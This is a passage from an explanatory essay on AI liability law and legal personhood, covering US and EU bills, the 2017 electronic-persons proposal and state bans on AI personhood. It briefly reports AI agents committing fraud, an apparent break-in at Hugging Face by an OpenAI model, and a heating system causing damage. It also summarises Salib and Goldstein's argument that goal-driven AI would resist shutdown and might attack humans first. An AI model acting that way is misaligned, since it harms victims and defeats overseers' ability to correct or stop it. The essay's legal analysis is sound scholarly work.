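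Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor and one of O'Keefe's co-authors on law-following AI, thinks negligence suits general-purpose models better than the alternatives because it is flexible and takes more account of how a risky activity benefits other people. But *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) concludes that tort liability is inadequate for governing the most advanced AI and in some respects "actively perverse". Ramakrishnan would give government bodies or neutral experts the power to investigate and reduce the risks before harm occurs.

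Negligence law can discourage a company from testing its model, because finding a danger creates evidence against it. Under strict liability, the company has to pay for the harm regardless of what it knew, so it has more reason to look for dangers.

### Making whoever runs the AI guilty of its crimes

That argument also came up in the discussion of *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The post, published soon after the Hugging Face break-in, goes much further than Rhode Island's bill. Its proposal would make whoever deploys a model liable for the model's actions as if they were the deployer's own. If an offence requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it, even if no person did. The rule would extend to criminal law, so OpenAI could be guilty of hacking Hugging Face.

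One proposal would make the deployer responsible rather than the company that trained the model. Google would be responsible for Kimi, a Chinese open model, if it ran Kimi on its own hardware, and so would a person who ran DeepSeek at home be responsible for DeepSeek. This would protect developers who give their models away, but it would shift responsibility to small companies and individuals, who are less able to make a model safe.

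One commenter compared an AI to a dog. If your dog bites a stranger, it is fair to make you pay for the stitches, but not to treat you as if you had bitten the stranger yourself. The author replied that an AI is more like an employee than a dog. Another commenter pointed out that prosecutors would rarely charge a company over a single crime by a junior employee. They could charge the employee instead, but with an AI there may be nobody to charge.

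The proposal is least attractive when applied to individuals. A company whose AI committed a crime would usually pay a fine, but a person running the AI at home could go to prison without having intended or even noticed the crime. The author would be lenient with individuals. But if the aim is to make deployers pay for safeguards, civil liability could do this without convicting people who did nothing wrong.

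"No-fault" more often refers to schemes that pay victims without a lawsuit, such as New Zealand's accident fund. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) treats these schemes as an alternative to both lawsuits and immunity in exchange for safeguards. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits and no right to sue for the harms it covers. Such a scheme could pay an injured patient quickly without anyone comparing a machine with a doctor. It suits fraud less well, and Logue would leave financial AI mainly to existing law.

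### The same comparison in other laws

Legislators have used the comparison with a human more often to define dangers than to compensate victims. The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), came closest to creating liability. The 2025 bill took its thresholds from this act, which would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care against "critical harms", including disasters caused by an AI whose conduct would have been a serious crime "if committed by a human". The state's attorney general could have sued for damages, but only if the developer had violated its own duties under the act.

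California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) cited more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous month. A year later he signed SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls "much narrower". New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies that can make a model dangerous. Lawlessness here means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have.

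| Text | What the comparison with a human covers | What it means for developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Serious crimes that cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage | A duty of reasonable care, with penalties and damages for breaking it |
| SB 53 | Murder, assault, extortion or theft that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion | Publish a plan for managing the risk and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million |
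| RAISE Act | Serious crimes on a similarly catastrophic scale | Publish safety plans and report incidents, with penalties for failing to |
| EU code of practice | Disregard for legal duties in general | Consider this tendency when assessing the model's risks |

None of these would get the retired teacher her money back. SB 53 covers theft by deception, but if each victim lost $40,000, the agent would have to defraud more than 25,000 people in a single incident before the risk counted as catastrophic. Even then, the developer would have to manage and report the risk, and the penalties would go to the state. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, an earlier version of New York's bill was even narrower in one respect, because a harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

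### Europe's test of a defective product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable, however careful it was, if its software causes harm because it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Unlike under Rhode Island's bill, liability doesn't depend on whether a human would have been liable. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

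This reverses the result in the fire alarm case. Under the directive, if a product is meant to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to do so. The neighbour could therefore probably claim for the house, even though a human guard would have been just as slow. The hospital patient's case is less certain. A system that misses a faint tumour is not defective merely because a better one exists, but patients may be entitled to expect more from it than from a doctor, particularly if its maker advertised it that way.

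The teacher could not recover her $40,000 under the directive, though Rhode Island's bill would have given her the money. An agent that steals people's identities is surely less safe than the public is entitled to expect, but the directive does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If the agent had also wiped her computer, she could claim the cost of recovering her family photographs, but still not the $40,000.

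For losses that it does cover, the directive makes it considerably easier for victims to prove their case. If a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its connection with the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

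The directive is also more lenient towards developers in some ways. It exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which Rhode Island's bill did not. In most countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might use this defence if its agent behaved in a way that no existing test could have revealed. Under Rhode Island's bill, the developer would still have been liable.

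The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The teacher would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault, but the proposal could have helped her connect that fault to her loss. Without it, her chances depend on where she lives, since French law compensates financial losses caused by carelessness much more readily than German law does.

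## Legal personhood for AI: the European proposal and the American bans

Rhode Island's bill and the new European directive both make a company pay for the damage its AI causes. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) raised the possibility that the most advanced robots might one day have to pay for the damage they cause. This resolution asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules for robots.

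The politicians were worried about robots that learn from experience. They wrote that, under existing rules, a victim could claim compensation if the harm was traceable to a maker, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. If a robot made its own decisions, there might be no such person.

They listed six options for the Commission to study. Most were about money: compulsory insurance like that for cars, compensation funds for uninsured harm, limited liability for owners and manufacturers who paid into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last was to give at least the most sophisticated robots, "in the long run", the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

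The passage mentions only responsibility, although newspapers often treated the proposal as a plan for robot rights. The same resolution stated that, at least for now, a human, not a robot, must be responsible. Its definition of a smart robot required at least a minor physical body, so it would not have covered a software agent like the one that cancelled a stranger's gym booking.

### Why the experts objected

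In 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter asking the Commission to drop the idea of legal personhood for robots. More than 150 experts had signed it by April (Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*), and 257 by June (RENFORCE Blog, 2018, *Legal Status of Robots*). The signatories called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They believed the politicians had taken their picture of robots from science fiction and were wrong to think that humans could not be liable for what learning machines do.

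The signatories also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model for robots. If robots had the status of natural persons, they might acquire human rights. Company status would not fit either, according to the letter as quoted in UP' Magazine, because a company has natural persons behind it who represent and direct it.

The first of these arguments is a weak objection to the resolution, since a company can be a legal person without being able to vote or marry. The second is more serious. When somebody sues a company, its directors decide whether to settle, and shareholders can replace them if they decide badly. A human or company would have to make such decisions for an electronic person too, and a victim might reasonably ask why they can't sue that human or company instead.

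In November 2019, a group of experts advising the Commission also rejected personhood. They pointed out that civil liability is useless against a defendant without assets, so giving a robot duties but no property would not help anyone. If a driverless car had too little money to compensate its victims, the victims would try to sue whoever benefited from the car. If it had as much money as existing insurance would pay, making it a legal person would be a formality.

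The group preferred a form of equal treatment that would extend employers' vicarious liability to machines that take the place of human staff. If a surgeon employed by a hospital injures a patient by mistake, the hospital is liable. Under the group's approach, the hospital would also be liable if a surgical robot injured a patient through a comparable malfunction, even one that a careful hospital could not have foreseen. The patient would have a defendant with money, and the robot would remain property.

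The European Parliament came to share this view in its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which called legal personality for AI unnecessary because the harm AI systems cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Parliament instead wanted strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems. The Commission never proposed electronic persons.

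### A defendant with $50,000

A company can pay damages because it has a registered identity, owns property and can be sued. The same would have to be true of an electronic person. Under the European Parliament's 2017 scheme, anyone could use a robot's registration number to look up its fund, who had contributed, and the limit on its liability for property damage. To answer a lawsuit, an electronic person would also need an address and probably a human representative. Its money could come from a deposit by its owner, a fee paid when it went on the market, or its own earnings if the law let it keep them.

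Registration is harder for software because a developer may run 10,000 copies of the same agent. If all the copies count as one legal person, a single faulty copy could use up the fund meant to protect everybody. If each copy is a separate person, each may own almost nothing, and its owner could delete it as soon as someone sued.

Personhood could settle who is treated as having acted and, if there is enough money, who pays. A court would still have to choose a standard, such as reasonable care or strict liability, to decide whether the AI had done anything wrong.

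Suppose a property company registers an AI system as a legal person and gives it a $50,000 fund. The system controls the heating in a large block of flats. During a cold spell it turns off the boilers to save fuel, the pipes burst, and the residents lose $2 million. A court finds the AI negligent because a competent caretaker would have kept the heating on. The fund covers $50,000, leaving $1.95 million unpaid. The table assumes that no human was careless, that the property company has $5 million, and that insurance pays only what the fund cannot.

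| Rule | AI's fund pays | Insurer pays | Property company pays | Residents bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is liable, no insurance | $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,950,000 |
| Only the AI is liable, $1 million of compulsory cover | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $950,000 |
| Only the AI is liable, $2 million of compulsory cover | $50,000 | $1,950,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The AI is liable, and its owner must pay the rest | $50,000 | $0 | $1,950,000 | $0 |
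| The AI is not a person, and its owner is liable | No fund | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 |

The property company pays the same amount in the last two rows, since it supplied the $50,000. If the residents can recover from the owner, the AI's personhood adds only paperwork. If they can't, personhood protects the owner at the residents' expense unless there is enough insurance. Even with recourse to the owner, the residents would still bear $1.65 million if the property company had only $300,000 left. Compulsory insurance would then protect them better, but the law can require it without making the AI a person, as it does for cars.

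The rule also affects how carefully the owner behaves. Suppose the chance of this accident is 1 percent a year, and a $5,000 annual inspection would halve it. The inspection is worth buying because it prevents $10,000 of expected harm. But an owner who can lose only the $50,000 fund saves just $250 a year by inspecting, and so won't do it. If the owner were fully insured at a price that reflects the risk, inspecting would also cut the premium by $9,750, and the owner would inspect. An insurer that charged every building the same premium would remove most of that incentive.

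Roman law had a similar device. Slaves were not legal persons, but a master could give a slave a *peculium*, a fund to trade with. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that a master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered, but for other dealings connected with the fund he was liable only up to its value. A legislature could therefore cap an owner's liability for an AI without making the AI a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang would keep AI as property and use evidence of how it works to trace fault back to people.

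In fairness to the 2017 proposal, owners can already limit their losses. The property company, for example, could put its heating system into a subsidiary with $50,000. But the people running a subsidiary remain liable for their own negligence, and courts occasionally make the parent company pay if the subsidiary was a sham. A law creating AI persons would need equivalent rules, and judges would have to decide what counts as a sham AI person.

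### What personhood would be for

Long before the European debate, the American law professor Lawrence Solum wrote *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He thought that asking whether an AI should be a legal person means asking which rights and duties it should have. He used the example of an AI serving as a trustee, who manages property for somebody else's benefit. The AI would need the power to buy and sell the trust's investments and a duty to follow the trust's terms, but it would not need freedom of speech. Solum considered the objection that an AI trustee could not compensate anyone for its mistakes, and replied that it could be insured.

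Under Solum's approach, the European dispute seems less about what robots are. The residents of the flats need a defendant with money, whether or not the heating system has an inner life. But a legislature that creates a bundle of rights and duties also has to consider who will exploit it.

In *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept that the law could make an AI a person. Their main worry is that people would use an AI's legal personhood to avoid liability for what they do through the AI. They also fear that the AI itself might violate somebody's rights, and that a court would have no effective way to hold it to account. One of their precedents is the International Tin Council, which governments set up to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds,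 and British courts held that its member governments did not have to pay its debts because the Council was a separate legal person.

The Tin Council's creditors were in the same position as the residents in the first row of the table, even though the Council's member governments could easily have paid. The precedent is a good argument against legal personhood for an AI with a small fund and an owner shielded from liability. The argument is weaker if the AI is fully insured, but then it is hard to see what purpose personhood would serve.

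Pope Leo XIV made a related moral objection on 30 October 2026, when he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. A law could make an AI a legal person and still keep its owner fully liable, which would address the financial part of this concern. But people might still start to blame the machine and stop asking who deployed it.

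Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, discuss AI rights for a different purpose, which is to keep humans safe. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) considers future AI systems that are powerful and have goals that conflict with ours. Humans would want to switch such systems off or change their goals, and the systems would have reason to prevent this, so each side may do best by attacking first.

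Suppose, for illustration, that humans and AI each get 3 if they leave each other alone. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so both attack and get 1. Now suppose that peace also allows trade worth 2 to each side. Each side then gets 5 from peace, which is more than the 4 from a surprise attack.

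Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems would need three rights for this to work. They would need the right to make binding contracts, because otherwise humans could take their work and refuse to pay. They would also need the right to own property, so that they could keep what they earned, and the right to sue, without which the other two would be worth little. Kolt expects AI agents to use contracts and courts anyway, for example to buy market data for a start-up and demand a refund if the seller does not deliver. But the refund would belong to the start-up, whereas Salib and Goldstein want the AI itself to have something to lose.

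Even with trade, attacking remains the best response to an opponent who is about to attack, so each side must still trust the other to some extent. The gains from trade could also disappear if AI systems became so capable that they needed nothing humans could sell them. Another concern is that the right to own property would let AI systems accumulate it. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that takes no firm position on personhood, mentions the danger that AI systems could legally gather resources and concentrate power.

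An AI that had earned and kept $3 million could compensate the residents for the burst pipes, but Salib and Goldstein's argument has little to do with that case. They would want the AI to have property even if its owner had agreed to pay every claim. Their argument also depends on the AI having goals that money helps it achieve, while the European proposal would work no differently for a machine without goals.

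### The American bans

American legislators have mostly taken the opposite approach. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports bills in twelve states since 2022 that would deny AI legal personhood, declare that it is not conscious, or set related rules. Four states have enacted such a bill.

| State | What the text provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Law since 2022 |
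| North Dakota | No legal personhood for AI | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Government bodies may not recognise AI as a legal person | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | "Person" in the state's code does not include AI, software or any machine | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | No personhood for AI | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio | No legal personhood; AI is "nonsentient" | Pending in June 2026 |
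| Missouri | AI systems are "non-sentient entities" under state law | Pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | AI is not a person and cannot be a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 |

Some of these measures were not mainly about AI. The Idaho statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, also denies personhood to "environmental elements", animals and inanimate objects, but it protects the status of companies and other bodies that state law already recognised. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that a Washington legislator introduced a similar bill after voters in the city of Everett gave a river legal rights. His list of things that could not be persons included AI, the weather and astronomical objects. Bills in South Carolina and Missouri had the same list, and all three bills took their definitions from Utah's law.

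Newer measures focus on AI. The sponsors of Tennessee's law pointed to companies appointing robots as chief executives and chatbots appearing on election ballots, according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Their original bill would also have excluded AI from the legal meaning of "life". The enacted version, which passed the House 93–2, concerns the word "person", according to FastDemocracy. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard said AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He also wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI".

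That last aim is sensible, but a ban on personhood does little to achieve it, and Air Canada lost its chatbot case without such a ban. If the heating system in the flats is not a person, the residents can't sue it, but they still need a rule that makes somebody else liable. California's AB 316 is more useful to them because it removes the defence that an AI acted autonomously, without defining personhood.

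Ohio's House Bill 469 goes further than liability requires. Under the bill, no AI system "shall be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness ...". When its sponsor, Thad Claggett, was asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the belief that humans bear God's image. The law can decide who pays for damage involving AI without settling whether AI could have inner experience, just as it does not need companies to be conscious. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, finds a similar difficulty in Idaho and Utah. Legislators there tied personhood to genetics, which the article points out cannot explain why both states recognise companies as persons.

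A later legislature can repeal such laws, as it can any ordinary statute. An article in The Regulatory Review therefore goes too far when it says they close the question permanently because none expires or requires a scientific review. But legislators seldom return to a law that causes no visible trouble, so the article's suggestion of a ten-year expiry date has some merit. A court could also strike down a ban. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, has challenged Utah's law on the ground that the legislature has intruded on the role of the courts. The case was pending in June 2026.

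### Whether the bans also rule out duties

Courts can still apply the as-if-human test under all of these laws. A court can ask whether a human caretaker would have been negligent without treating the heating system as a person, and it can order the property company to pay. A state could still require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, because that duty falls on the developer.

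The American bans are more of an obstacle to Cullen O'Keefe's proposal to give AI agents duties without rights. Tennessee's law defines "person" to exclude AI, so where an existing statute forbids a "person" to do something, a court there cannot extend the prohibition to an AI agent. But the definition would not block a new statute that began "an AI agent shall not".

Idaho's law is less clear because it does not define personhood. If the word means the capacity to hold both rights and duties, an agent with duties alone is not a person, and the ban does not apply to it. But a judge could instead reason that owing legal duties is part of being a person, and refuse to recognise an agent's duties without new legislation. A later statute that expressly gave agents duties would normally prevail over the 2022 ban, so the ban limits Idaho's courts more than its legislature.

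The bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin come closest to ruling out legal duties for AI. Under them, an AI could not own property, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for harm, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. That would rule out the European electronic person and probably also block O'Keefe's way of making employers vicariously liable for their AI agents' wrongs. A law meant to stop companies from avoiding liability by blaming their software could therefore make them harder to hold liable, unless it also made them directly liable.

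Kentucky's proposal also addresses criminal law. Representative Adrielle Camuel wants to confirm that nobody can use AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. This would help prosecute a defendant who had the required intent but blamed the AI. It would not have helped much with the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended it.
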